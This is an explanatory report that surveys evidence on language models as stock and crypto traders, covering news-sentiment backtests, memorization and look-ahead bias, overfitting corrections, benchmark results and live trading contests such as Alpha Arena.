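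Pure news continued to predict returns for up to 18 months, much longer than the two days that Lopez-Lira and Tang found for headlines. The method also helps explain why prices recovered in Tetlock's study but kept moving in the direction GPT-4 predicted. Investors react too little to some kinds of news, including criminal charges against a company and dense numerical guidance about earnings. They react too much to ambiguous warnings and to stories that attract a lot of attention. A trader who followed the tone of every article would bet in the wrong direction on the news that investors overreact to.

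Didisheim and colleagues found no sign that the pattern weakened late in their sample. But the sample ends in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, so it can't show whether the pattern continued as language models spread. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, provide some support for the idea that prices are slow to reflect information in text. They found that what a model had learned from old public text was related to companies' later results and returns, even after controlling for standard measures of valuation.

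*Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (Kirtac, 2026) covers more recent news, from June 2024 to January 2026. Kirtac trained a small version of Llama 3 on earlier articles and their effects on prices. The model's portfolio gained 180% after costs of 5 basis points a trade, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.85, while a portfolio based on the Loughran–McDonald word list lost 9%. There are reasons to doubt these results, which would mean that the edge had not faded at all. The paper reports that the word-list portfolio gained 0.08% a day on average, which at the reported volatility should have produced a gain of roughly 30% rather than a loss. The model's 79% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because for articles published before the market opened it can include the price movement on the day of the news. When Kirtac repeated the test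 with public data, the Sharpe ratio was 0.92, much closer to what Lopez-Lira and Tang found for 2024.

Tests on large companies have produced conflicting results. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), AI agents ranked the companies in the Russell 1000, an index of the largest US companies, and their top 20 picks earned an alpha of 18.4 basis points a day. That is about 46% a year, which would be remarkably high for some of the most closely watched shares in the world. Trading costs were less than a tenth of the alpha. However, the agents couldn't identify the shares that would do badly.

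*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) found no similar result. It tested agents based on five newer models on 56 large US companies, at two moments when some profit might remain: before scheduled earnings announcements, and after falls of at least 3% on bad news. Buying before all 598 announcements earned 18.1 basis points per announcement after costs, almost all of it in 2020, and no agent did better. After the 409 falls, one agent based on Google's Gemini bought 96% of the time, and no agent's picks did better than buying after every fall. An earlier test on the same data, in which the agents traded after ordinary headlines, also found no significant alpha.

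### Why a real pattern may earn little

Prices can be slow to reflect news even when no one can make much money from the delay. Professional traders have little reason to follow a small company if they can buy only a few thousand dollars' worth of its shares before moving the price. Prices reflect bad news even more slowly, because short selling costs money and is sometimes impossible. GPT-4 earned most of its paper profit from small companies and bad news.

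The cost of a trade has two main parts. The *spread* is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept. *Market impact* is how far an order moves the price against the person who placed it. Suppose a model's picks rise by 20 basis points on average after good news, and that for one of these shares the highest bid is $9.995 and the lowest asking price is $10.005. Someone who buys and later sells, taking the best available price each time, loses the spread of one cent, or 10 basis points. Suppose also that the combined impact of the purchase and sale costs 1 basis point for every $10,000 in the order.

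| Size of order | Gain from the forecast | Spread | Market impact | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | $20 | $10 | $1 | $9 |
| $50,000 | $100 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| $100,000 | $200 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $400 | $200 | $400 | −$200 |

The forecast is equally good in every row. The trader's largest profit is $25, on an order of $50,000, and at $100,000 the costs equal the whole gain. A fund that found 40 such trades every working day would make about $250,000 a year, and more capital wouldn't increase that amount. The fund would still have to pay for data and staff.

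Lopez-Lira and Tang avoid the spread by assuming that the strategy trades in the opening and closing auctions, where all orders go through at a single price. The strategy would still face price impact and fees for borrowing shares. Trading less often helps a little. With trading costs of 10 basis points, the Sharpe ratio rises from 1.29 to 1.34 when the strategy adjusts only a quarter of its positions each day.

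Returns from trading on the predictions of FinText, a small language model trained on financial text, depended heavily on company size. LeCompte's *Streamlined, Focused AI and Stock Return Prediction* reports that a portfolio with equal amounts in each share returned 145% a year before costs, while one weighted by market value, and so dominated by large companies, returned 37%. Trading costs cut the Sharpe ratio of the equal-weighted portfolio from 3.45 to 1.50. The value-weighted portfolio, which could absorb large sums, lost money after costs, with a Sharpe ratio of −0.64.

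Didisheim and colleagues dispute that large companies' share prices reflect news more accurately than small companies' do. Their strategy's Sharpe ratio was 1.4 for large companies and 2.7 for small ones, but they attribute much of the difference to having fewer large companies to spread the risk across. When they drew equally small samples from companies of all sizes, the ratio was 1.5. If they are right, a news strategy could profitably invest more money than the other studies suggest.

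A different problem with their strategy is that it gains little on each position. The pure-news portfolio earned only about 4.8% a year on the total value of the shares it bought and sold short. Its Sharpe ratio is high because the returns hardly varied. To get the 30% a year that Didisheim and colleagues report, an investor would have to hold roughly $6 of positions for each dollar of capital. The portfolio also trades about $1.50 a month for every dollar it holds, so a cost of 10 basis points per dollar traded would take 1.8 of the 4.8 percentage points. Averaging the news over six months reduces trading, and Didisheim and colleagues find that, after costs, this version still beats all 132 of the older patterns they compared it with.

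Few investors seem to have turned any of this into higher returns. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that funds other than hedge funds earned no significant extra return from adopting generative AI. An AI system that started with very little money would at least benefit from placing small orders. In the example above, a system with $10,000 that made one trade a day would keep 9 of the 20 basis points, which compounds to about 25% a year. It would need more than seven years at that rate to reach $50,000, but the Sharpe ratio of GPT-4's headline strategy fell by four fifths in less than three years.

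## How much apparent trading skill is memory or luck?

Most evidence that language models can trade comes from backtests, which run a strategy on past data. Two kinds of error can make a worthless strategy look good. *Look-ahead bias* means using information that was not available at the time of the trade. *Backtest overfitting* means trying many strategies on the same data and keeping the one that did best, perhaps by chance. Language models make both errors more likely, because their training data may cover the test period and because trying another strategy takes only another prompt.

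### Trading on news from after the close

Look-ahead bias can arise without any memory. Suppose a company reports record profits at 16:05 New York time, five minutes after the stock market closes, and its shares open 4% higher the next morning. A researcher who matches headlines to prices by calendar date will pair this headline with that day's closing price. The backtest then buys at the close and records a 4% gain, although nobody could have read the news by then.

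Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured this effect on headlines about large US companies from 2026. The test used a simple rule of buying a share for one day after a headline said the company had beaten estimates or raised its outlook, and selling it short after a miss or a cut. When headlines were matched by calendar date and trades ran from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade. When headlines were matched by publication time and trades started at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points when matched by calendar date and lost 8.3 when matched by publication time.

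Accurate publication times keep a backtest from trading on news before it was public, and Lopez-Lira and Tang used them to test a GPT-4 strategy based on headlines. But the model may still draw on what it read in training about later events.

### What a model remembers

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested how much financial history GPT-4o can recall. The model's training data end in October 2023. Its figures for the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were off by an average of 0.61% for trading days before that cutoff and 16.9% for later days. When given a day's front-page *Wall Street Journal* headlines without the date, it named the right month and year 90% of the time for days before the cutoff and 21% of the time for days after it.

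The model recalled share prices more accurately for large companies than for small ones. In the decade before the cutoff, its month-end prices were off by about 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth. The profits in the headline studies came mostly from small companies, so memory is somewhat less likely to explain them.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. In one test, GPT-4o was instructed in its system prompt to use nothing from after 2010. For 98% of later quarters, it still correctly said whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5%. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model refused to answer for 38 of 51 later quarters and answered correctly for 69% of the rest. The repeated instruction may have stopped the model from using what it knew, or the model may have been imitating a forecaster who didn't know the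 answer.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a model's outputs alone can't show whether it predicted a past outcome or remembered it. A backtest needs forecasts from a model trained only on text up to the forecast date, but the researcher can only query one trained the same way on all available text. The researcher can instruct that model to ignore later information. Without further assumptions, though, its answers are consistent with any answers the date-limited model might have given. A good forecast about the past may therefore be recall, and a bad one may come from a model that remembers the outcome but answers as if it didn't.

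The problem also affects tasks that look like simple reading. A model that has read about the 2008 crisis may rate a 2007 article about the housing market as negative, even if the article seemed optimistic at the time. Extracting a name or a reported number is usually safe, because the right answer doesn't depend on what happened later.

### Hiding the company's name

Another remedy is to keep the model from recognising the company. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company names and well-known products in headlines with "Blahblahblah". They had GPT-3.5 rate the original and the anonymised headlines, and traded on each set of ratings. The table gives the average daily returns in basis points, before costs.

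| Source of headlines | Period | With names | Without names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collected from the web | January 2015 to September 2021, within the training data | 25.08 | 30.97 |
| Thomson Reuters | The same | 10.74 | 13.84 |
| Collected from the web | October 2021 to December 2022, after the training data | 16.32 | 11.09 |
| Thomson Reuters | The same | 6.07 | 12.23 |

Hiding the names raised GPT-3.5's returns in the first period, although only the Thomson Reuters difference was significant at the 5% level. If the model had profited from remembering what shares did the next day, its returns should have fallen. Glasserman and Lin think that general knowledge about a company distracts the model from the headline. For example, GPT-3.5 rated a headline about the drug company Pfizer agreeing to buy its rival Allergan for $160 billion as bad for Allergan when the companies were named,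 but good when they were anonymized. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but the deal fell through six months later, and knowing this may have skewed the model's prediction for the next day.

The comparison measures only the net effect of recall and distraction, so it could hide some helpful recall. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, the study that used Llama 3.3 and Bloomberg headlines, looked for recall more directly by scoring how likely the model was to draw on memory for each headline. Where that score was one standard deviation higher, the link between the model's rating and the next day's return was about a third stronger than usual. Some of that model's apparent skill was therefore probably memory.

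Anonymizing also works poorly on long documents. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified 66% of the large companies and 31% of the small ones. It recognized Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. From a single anonymized headline, it identified only 7.5% of the largest companies, against 1.4% by random guessing. Anonymizing headlines is fairly effective, but it also removes information a trader could legitimately have used, such as what the company sells.

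### Models that have not read the future

A more direct remedy is to train a model only on text from before the test. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained on text up to a particular year, and tests them on 61,290 company-days of headlines from 2014 to 2024. A headline rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher. The figure was 29.5 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model whose training data included later text. Memory therefore seems to have added little, and a model can evidently extract something useful from headlines without having been trained on later text. However, the dated models have only 1.3 billion parameters, so they may not show how much a far larger model remembers. Training a leading model afresh for every year of a backtest would be extremely expensive.

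Researchers can also test an existing model on events from after its training data ended, but they need to know when that was. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for using these models, makes a guarantee about the training data a condition for valid prediction research. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) notes that companies that don't disclose their training data rarely let researchers verify such a guarantee. Live contests such as Alpha Arena avoid this problem, but researchers can't rerun the same trading day.

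The other drawback is the short time between a model's training cutoff and its replacement by a newer model. Luck can strongly affect returns over only a few months.

### The best of many worthless strategies

If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, the ratio measured over y years will typically miss zero by about 1/√y. Over one year, a worthless strategy therefore has about a one-in-six chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1. If someone tries several such strategies, the best of them will probably look much better than that. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected highest Sharpe ratio among N independent worthless strategies:

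E[max] ≈ (1/√y) × [ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)) ].

Here γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. The function Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a value of the standard normal distribution. For example, Z⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of draws from that distribution fall below 1.28. For ten strategies over one year, the formula gives 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or about 1.57. Many investors would be pleased with that ratio, although it comes from picking the luckiest of ten useless strategies.

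| Strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year | Five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

Someone who tests four language models with five prompts on five lists of shares has tried 100 combinations. The results would be correlated, so they would amount to fewer than 100 independent trials, but researchers can easily run a search like this and leave it out of a paper. Bailey and colleagues point out that analysts and academics rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors can't judge how overfitted a strategy is. If price movements tend to reverse, an overfitted strategy can lose money rather than just break even, because it was chosen to fit past movements.

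Overfitting probably doesn't explain the GPT-4 headline strategy's Sharpe ratio of 2.97 over 32 months before costs. By the formula, someone would have to try about a million worthless strategies over that period to expect one to do this well.

Bailey and López de Prado proposed a correction called the *deflated Sharpe ratio*. Despite its name, it is a probability:

DSR = Z( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)·SR²/4) ).

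SR is the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio per trading period, and T is the number of periods. SR₀ is the highest ratio expected from luck. It equals the bracket in the previous formula multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried. The skewness s measures how lopsided the returns are, and the kurtosis k measures how prone they are to extremes. Lopsided or extreme returns make an ordinary Sharpe ratio less reliable. For normally distributed returns, s is 0 and k is 3.

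Suppose the best of ten strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 after 252 trading days, its returns are normally distributed, and the ten annual ratios have a standard deviation of 1. If it were the only strategy tried, it would pass a test against a ratio of zero with 98% confidence. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which accounts for choosing the best of ten, is only about 66%. To reach 95%, the best strategy would need an annual ratio of about 3.2.

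The deflated Sharpe ratio's correction depends on a full count of the strategies tried and on how independent they were. A researcher who tests only one strategy may have picked it because other people's papers reported success, and those people may not have published their failures. The ratio also can't detect look-ahead bias, so a strategy tested with access to the next day's news would pass easily.

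### Longer tests on more companies

Published tests of trading agents have often been very small. The best-known results for FinMem, an agent that keeps a layered memory of past events, cover five shares over six months. TradingAgents, another system, was tested on three shares over three months. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built FINSABER to test whether such results hold up over two decades and more than 100 shares.

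Li and colleagues first repeated the original six-month test of FinMem. Its developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla, but Li and colleagues got 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Both beat holding Tesla, which lost 20%. Holding Netflix earned 43%, more than either version of the agent earned by trading it.

Tesla and Netflix are also shares that everyone now knows did well. Leaving out companies that failed makes strategies look better than they were, an error called *survivorship bias*. FINSABER avoids it by drawing shares from historical lists that include companies which later left the market. With five randomly chosen shares in each test window, the results were poor:

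| Strategy | Return per year | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying and holding | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 |

When Li and colleagues chose shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned more than buying and holding, at 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but its Sharpe ratio was lower. The agents were generally too cautious in rising markets and lost heavily in falling ones.

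Long backtests reduce the role of luck and make it harder to pick a flattering period, but they test models mostly on years the models have read about. FINSABER restricts the data it feeds to an agent by date, but it can't remove what the model learned in training, so a good result might reflect memory rather than skill. A bad result is more convincing evidence about skill, although the model's knowledge of later events could have distracted it and contributed to the result.

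### A test designed for both errors

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, deals with news timing, memory and luck in one experiment. It covers three periods in the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the long decline of 2022, and the rise from January to November 2026. An agent starts with $100,000 and may hold shares in up to ten of 56 large companies, but cannot sell short. After every fifth market close, it receives prices, indicators and the headlines published by then. Its orders go through at the next opening price and incur trading costs.

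Each period has a *named* run, in which the model sees the real companies and dates, and a *blind* run, in which it sees aliases such as S01, numbered days, and prices that all start at 100. Wang checked for leaks by replacing everything after a chosen day with random prices and headlines. If that changed anything the agent saw up to that day, information from the future had reached it. The original check missed several deliberately planted leaks because it tested days on which the agents made no decisions. After Wang moved it to decision days, it caught all 48 planted leaks.

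Six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta completed 91 runs. The table compares their average returns in the blind runs with those of an S&P 500 index fund and a rule that follows price trends.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | Trend rule | Lowest and highest model average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 17.2% | 67.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −5.9% | −8.4% to 1.4% |
| 2026 | 12.1% | 19.0% | −0.6% to 8.1% |

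All six models beat the fund in 2022, but mainly because they kept much of their money in cash. To estimate alpha, Wang fitted each run's daily returns above the risk-free rate to the equation

return = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + error.

The last three factors are the extra returns of small companies, growth companies and recent winners. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, and their average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, exposure to the four factors accounted for 78% of the return. This percentage uses absolute values, so a run with 7 points of return from exposure and −2 from alpha would score 7/(7 + 2), or 78%.

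Luck made a large difference to individual results. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

The agents' individual choices were no better. Wang compared each decision with the same decision about a random company from the same sector. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile, where chance would give 50. Shares that the agents sold beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.32% over the next five days. In 2020 the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its low, and they missed much of the recovery.

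All five models that traded regularly preferred shares with positive news. To test whether reading the news helped, Wang took the headlines away from two of them, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their total returns changed by −0.3 percentage points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7. Giving them headlines about the wrong companies made no significant difference either. The news was slightly predictive, as GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headline tone had a correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns. But a cost of 2.7 basis points each way would have eliminated the gain from trading on it.

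A model can have memorized how share prices moved and still fail to use that information when deciding what to buy. GPT-5.6 Luna was asked, without any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, and its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero. Yet seeing the companies' names did not improve its forecasts for 2022, and in runs that showed the names, it mostly just held more shares.

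These results apply to a fairly narrow kind of trading. Weekly decisions are too slow to catch the first minutes after a headline, and the prices of large US companies react to news faster than those of small ones. The 56 companies are also today's giants, which is why holding equal amounts of each earned 40.1% in 2020. The models range from one with 3 billion parameters to mid-size commercial ones, and they used public information without tools or a long-term memory. A larger model, or one with private data, might do better.

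A modest edge would also be hard to distinguish from luck in one agent's record. The typical alpha in Wang's runs had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so a true alpha of 5% would take about eight years of trading to detect.

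## What happens when language models trade in live markets?

A model that trades today cannot have read about tomorrow's prices, so live trading rules out look-ahead bias. It doesn't rule out luck, which matters more in a short contest. The measured annualized Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no edge typically differs from zero by about 1 over a year, 3 over six weeks, and 4.6 over 17 days. A trader with a true ratio of 1 would need about four years to get a measured ratio two standard errors above zero, and no public contest between language models has run nearly that long.

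### Alpha Arena's first season

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, which the startup Nof1 first ran from 18 October to early November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange whose trades anyone can check. They traded *perpetual futures*, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. These let a trader bet with leverage on a rise or fall in the price without owning the coin.

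Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the set-up. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices and volumes for six coins, standard indicators calculated from them, and the state of its account, but no news. It could open, hold or close a position. For each new position, it had to choose the size and leverage and write an exit plan.

On 19 October, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,026 with 20-fold leverage. The position was worth about $67,000, more than six times the whole account. Claude planned to sell if the price rose to $111,000 or fell to $106,361. That fall of 1.5% would have cost it a tenth of its money. Claude reviewed the trade 443 times over almost 16 hours without changing it. The price then reached $111,000, and the position closed automatically with a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

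Four of the six AI models in one trading tournament lost money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* agrees about the two winners but gives different losses for the other four.

| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance, from gains and losses in Protos |
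| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

On either set of figures, the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their money. Fees were a substantial part of the loss. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees. Qwen paid more, $1,654, although it made only 43 trades, probably because its positions were larger. According to Protos, each model made money on only 25% to 30% of its trades, so Qwen's profit came from a few large gains.

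By 27 October, a week before the contest ended, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated traders who picked trades at random in the same coins, with similar leverage and frequency, and found that about 10% of them would have done as well as the best model had by then. Among six such traders acting independently, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did that well. The models' final balances were also well within the range that random trading produced.

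Nof1 admits most of this. In its post, it lists the short season and the small sample among the contest's flaws, and says that trivial changes to the prompt greatly changed how the models traded. Azhang also said he had deliberately made the task hard by giving the models only long series of numbers, which language models handle badly.

### Thirty-two results in technology shares

Nof1 ran another round from 20 November to early December 2025, with eight models and a different market. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that the models traded tokens that track the share prices of large US technology companies, such as Tesla and Nvidia. Each model played four contests, with $10,000 in each. One was a baseline, one imposed strict limits on losses, one showed the models their rivals' balances and rankings, and one let them use as much leverage as they liked.

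Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of their combined $320,000. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the contest where it could see its rivals' results. It averaged 12.1% across all four contests, but less than 5% across the other three. The best of 32 results would look impressive even if every model traded at random. Nobody knows whether seeing the rankings helped. Grok made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen, which had won the first season with 43 trades, made 1,418 under the same prompt.

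Sina reported that a second full season, in which the models would have web search and more time to reason, had not started by late November 2026. Azhang doesn't think the models are ready to trade unaided. He said in a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor that they need sophisticated software and data around them "to even give them a chance."

### The same models in other contests

Models might have lost money in Alpha Arena because they received only numerical data. In *AI-Trader*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead let agents search the web and read the news. They tested six models in US and Chinese shares for five weeks from 1 October 2025, and in cryptocurrencies for the first two weeks of November. They thought several attempts at realistic trading conditions, including the earlier benchmark LiveTradeBench, still gave agents too little autonomy.

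Four of the six models made more than a negligible profit in US shares, and three beat a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. None beat the index in China, and only DeepSeek lost less than the index in cryptocurrencies. News helped in some cases and hurt in others. On 10 October, DeepSeek read about new US tariff threats against China and cut its technology holdings from about 99% to 70%, which reduced its losses when the market fell that day. Two weeks later, it missed a rally in Chinese shares because it had moved into banks and energy after reading a single article.

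In April 2026, HKU Business School in Hong Kong began testing how ten models trade, mainly in foreign exchange. Each started with $100,000 and chose its own strategy. After six weeks, the school's *Testing AI in the Real World* reported returns from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, while Grok made about 200. Neither trading more nor taking more risk reliably improved returns.

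The table compares three of the five model families that appear in all of these contests. The versions in Hong Kong were newer. The Alpha Arena row uses the figures from Protos.

| Contest | DeepSeek | Qwen | GPT | Market index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha Arena, first season | 4.9% | 22.3% | −62.7% | Not reported |
| AI-Trader, US shares | 8.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| AI-Trader, Chinese shares | −1.2% | −3.9% | −3.5% | 1.7% |
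| AI-Trader, cryptocurrencies | −12.2% | −16.9% | −16.4% | −14.3% |
| Hong Kong, mainly currencies | −15.1% | 9.9% | About 0% | Not reported |

Qwen came first in two of these contests and last of the three in the others. If some models were much better traders than others, the order should be roughly the same each time. The order can also change within a contest. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran five models for 30 days of paper trading, which means trading with pretend money at real prices. In each of several agent configurations, the models overtook one another between 19 and 29 times, so some of the ten possible pairs swapped places more than once. The models' ranking on tool use stayed the same throughout, and Grok, which ranked last on it, had the highest return.

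The blog Flat Circle has tracked 11 such contests. ThinkAdvisor reports that at least one model made money in each, but the median model was profitable in only two. Models with little skill would get roughly these results after trading costs.

### Thousands of vaults and a losing fleet

Thousands of agents can show much more about how agents behave than a few models trading for a few weeks. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two systems built by their company, DX Research Group, in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Their account is more believable because they reported bad results despite having a commercial reason to report good ones.

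The first system ran for 21 days from 26 February 2026. Users put ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into 3,505 *vaults*, which are accounts that agents traded for them. Every agent used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. About every five minutes, the model chose whether to buy, sell or wait in a market of 12 memecoins, which are tokens with no business behind them. The median vault ended with 49.2% of its stake, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit.

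The rules made losses likely. Each swap cost 2.3%, so swapping an entire stake 30 times would have halved it even if prices had never moved. The organisers also eliminated the weakest token from time to time. Users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. That is consistent with the median vault losing half its value only if large vaults did much better than small ones, or if some users withdrew ether that their agents had never traded.

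The agents also crowded into the same trades. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. Meng and Chen's theory of shared errors would predict something like this, since every agent ran on the same model and saw much the same market.

The second system, which started in June 2026, let users build agents to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. Most of these agents traded with $10,000 each in simulated money. Over four days in August, they made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange. Of the agents active that week, 15% were in profit, compared with 53% of the human accounts.

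The gap in win rates is weaker evidence than it looks. A trader can profit while losing most trades, as Qwen did in Alpha Arena. The agents' 41% comes from 353 trades, and Barton and colleagues warn that trades opened on the same day tend to win or lose together, which makes ordinary error margins about 2.5 times too narrow. The corrected standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so a nine-point gap could be due to chance. The human sample also came from a leaderboard and included only accounts holding between $1,000 and $100,000, which probably excludes many people who had already lost their money.

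The agents' record over seven weeks is more convincing. By 26 July they had lost $217,000 in total, and they would still have lost $148,000 if trading had been free. They would probably have lost more in real trading, because the simulation did not model how orders move prices and liquidated losing positions later than the exchange would have.

### Leverage that ignores volatility

Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 of the second system's completed positions into six groups by how volatile the coin's price had been. A typical hourly move was 0.31% in the calmest group and 1.75% in the most volatile. The median agent used fivefold leverage in every group, so a typical hour could change the money behind a position by about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.8% in the most volatile. To keep the risk equal, an agent that used fivefold leverage in the calmest group would have needed to take positions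 slightly smaller than its own money in the most volatile.

The agents took somewhat larger positions in more volatile coins. The median return fell from −0.11% in the least volatile group to −0.98% in the most volatile, and the share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. The agents could have avoided this mistake by calculating past volatility, which was easy and didn't require predicting prices.

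DX Research Group tried to fix the problem by telling the agents to work out how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents did this for 45% of the trades they opened, but chose the same position sizes as before. Of those trades, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. The developers think the agents stated the distance mainly when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

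A fixed exit rule would have worked better. When the developers recalculated the results as if every position had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the average result improved by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by avoiding liquidations. None of the rules they tried would have made the agents profitable.

### Settings that outweigh reasoning

Much of an agent's apparent judgment came from choices that people had made for it. Users set a risk level from 1 to 5, and each step up added about 0.4 to the agent's leverage. If a user wrote a leverage figure into the instructions, the agent mostly followed it. Agents kept their settings over many trades, and differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage, while market conditions mattered very little.

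Liquidations also depended on the agents' settings. Trend-following agents with the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions, and none were liquidated, compared with about 13 expected at the average rate for all agents.

In the clearest example, each agent's prompt listed the three coins that had risen most. Agents opened 290 positions in the third-ranked coin and 160 in the fourth, which the prompt left out, although coins on either side of the cutoff were otherwise alike. Showing four coins instead of three would have changed what hundreds of agents bought.

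These findings make it hard to compare models by their profits. A model may take large risks because a user asked it to, or buy a coin because a designer put it in the prompt. The findings also make the evidence on volatility harder to interpret, since an agent that follows its user's leverage setting might still understand the danger. The failed instruction about liquidation is stronger evidence, because the agents calculated the danger and did not act on it.

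### Do stronger models trade better?

Most of these live contests used models that newer ones have since overtaken. The closest thing to a test of a leading model from the second half of 2026 is a replay that DX Research Group ran in June. The group gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two other models 416 situations that its agents had faced over seven days, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best available one. The three models fell short by an average of 2.63 to 2.64 percentage points, and the differences between them were not significant.

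In a version where the models had to trade, their picks ranked between the 49th and 51st percentiles of the available choices. Random picks would rank at the 50th. When given the same situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, compared with 90% to 95% for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7. Claude Fable 5's answers cost about 25 times as much as those of the cheaper Qwen model.

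A week of replayed decisions can't show what a model would earn over months, especially if it could do its own research. Still, the result agrees with Wang's benchmark, in which no model had a significant alpha in data up to November 2026. Models have improved greatly at coding and mathematics, but so far they haven't visibly improved at trading.

### Platforms that sell tokens in AI traders

Some cryptocurrency projects say they already have profitable AI traders and sell tokens linked to them. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) closely studied ten prominent investment projects chosen from more than 1,900 projects labelled as AI. Only three, including Alpha Arena, actively traded pooled money. Two others put money into lending and similar services, and the remaining five gave advice or simulated trades.

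Yu and colleagues could not confirm that an AI system was making the trades, even when a project published its blockchain address. The blockchain shows that an account bought a token, but not whether a program or a person gave the order. They conclude that many of the projects offer no clear evidence of autonomous trading. The ten projects are not a random sample, so this doesn't show how common such projects are across the industry. In interviews, developers of one of the two main software frameworks for such agents said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, and developers of the other said that few agents on their platform could carry out advanced trades.

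The tokens were worth far more than the funds the agents managed. The token of one agent, Axelrod, reached a total value of $22.7 million, while the agent's own funds peaked at $2,244. In a separate group of 11 projects, Yu and colleagues estimated that 925,323 token holders had lost $191.7 million overall by the end of February 2026. About 28% of the holders were in profit, and the most successful 1% of those had made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all the gains.

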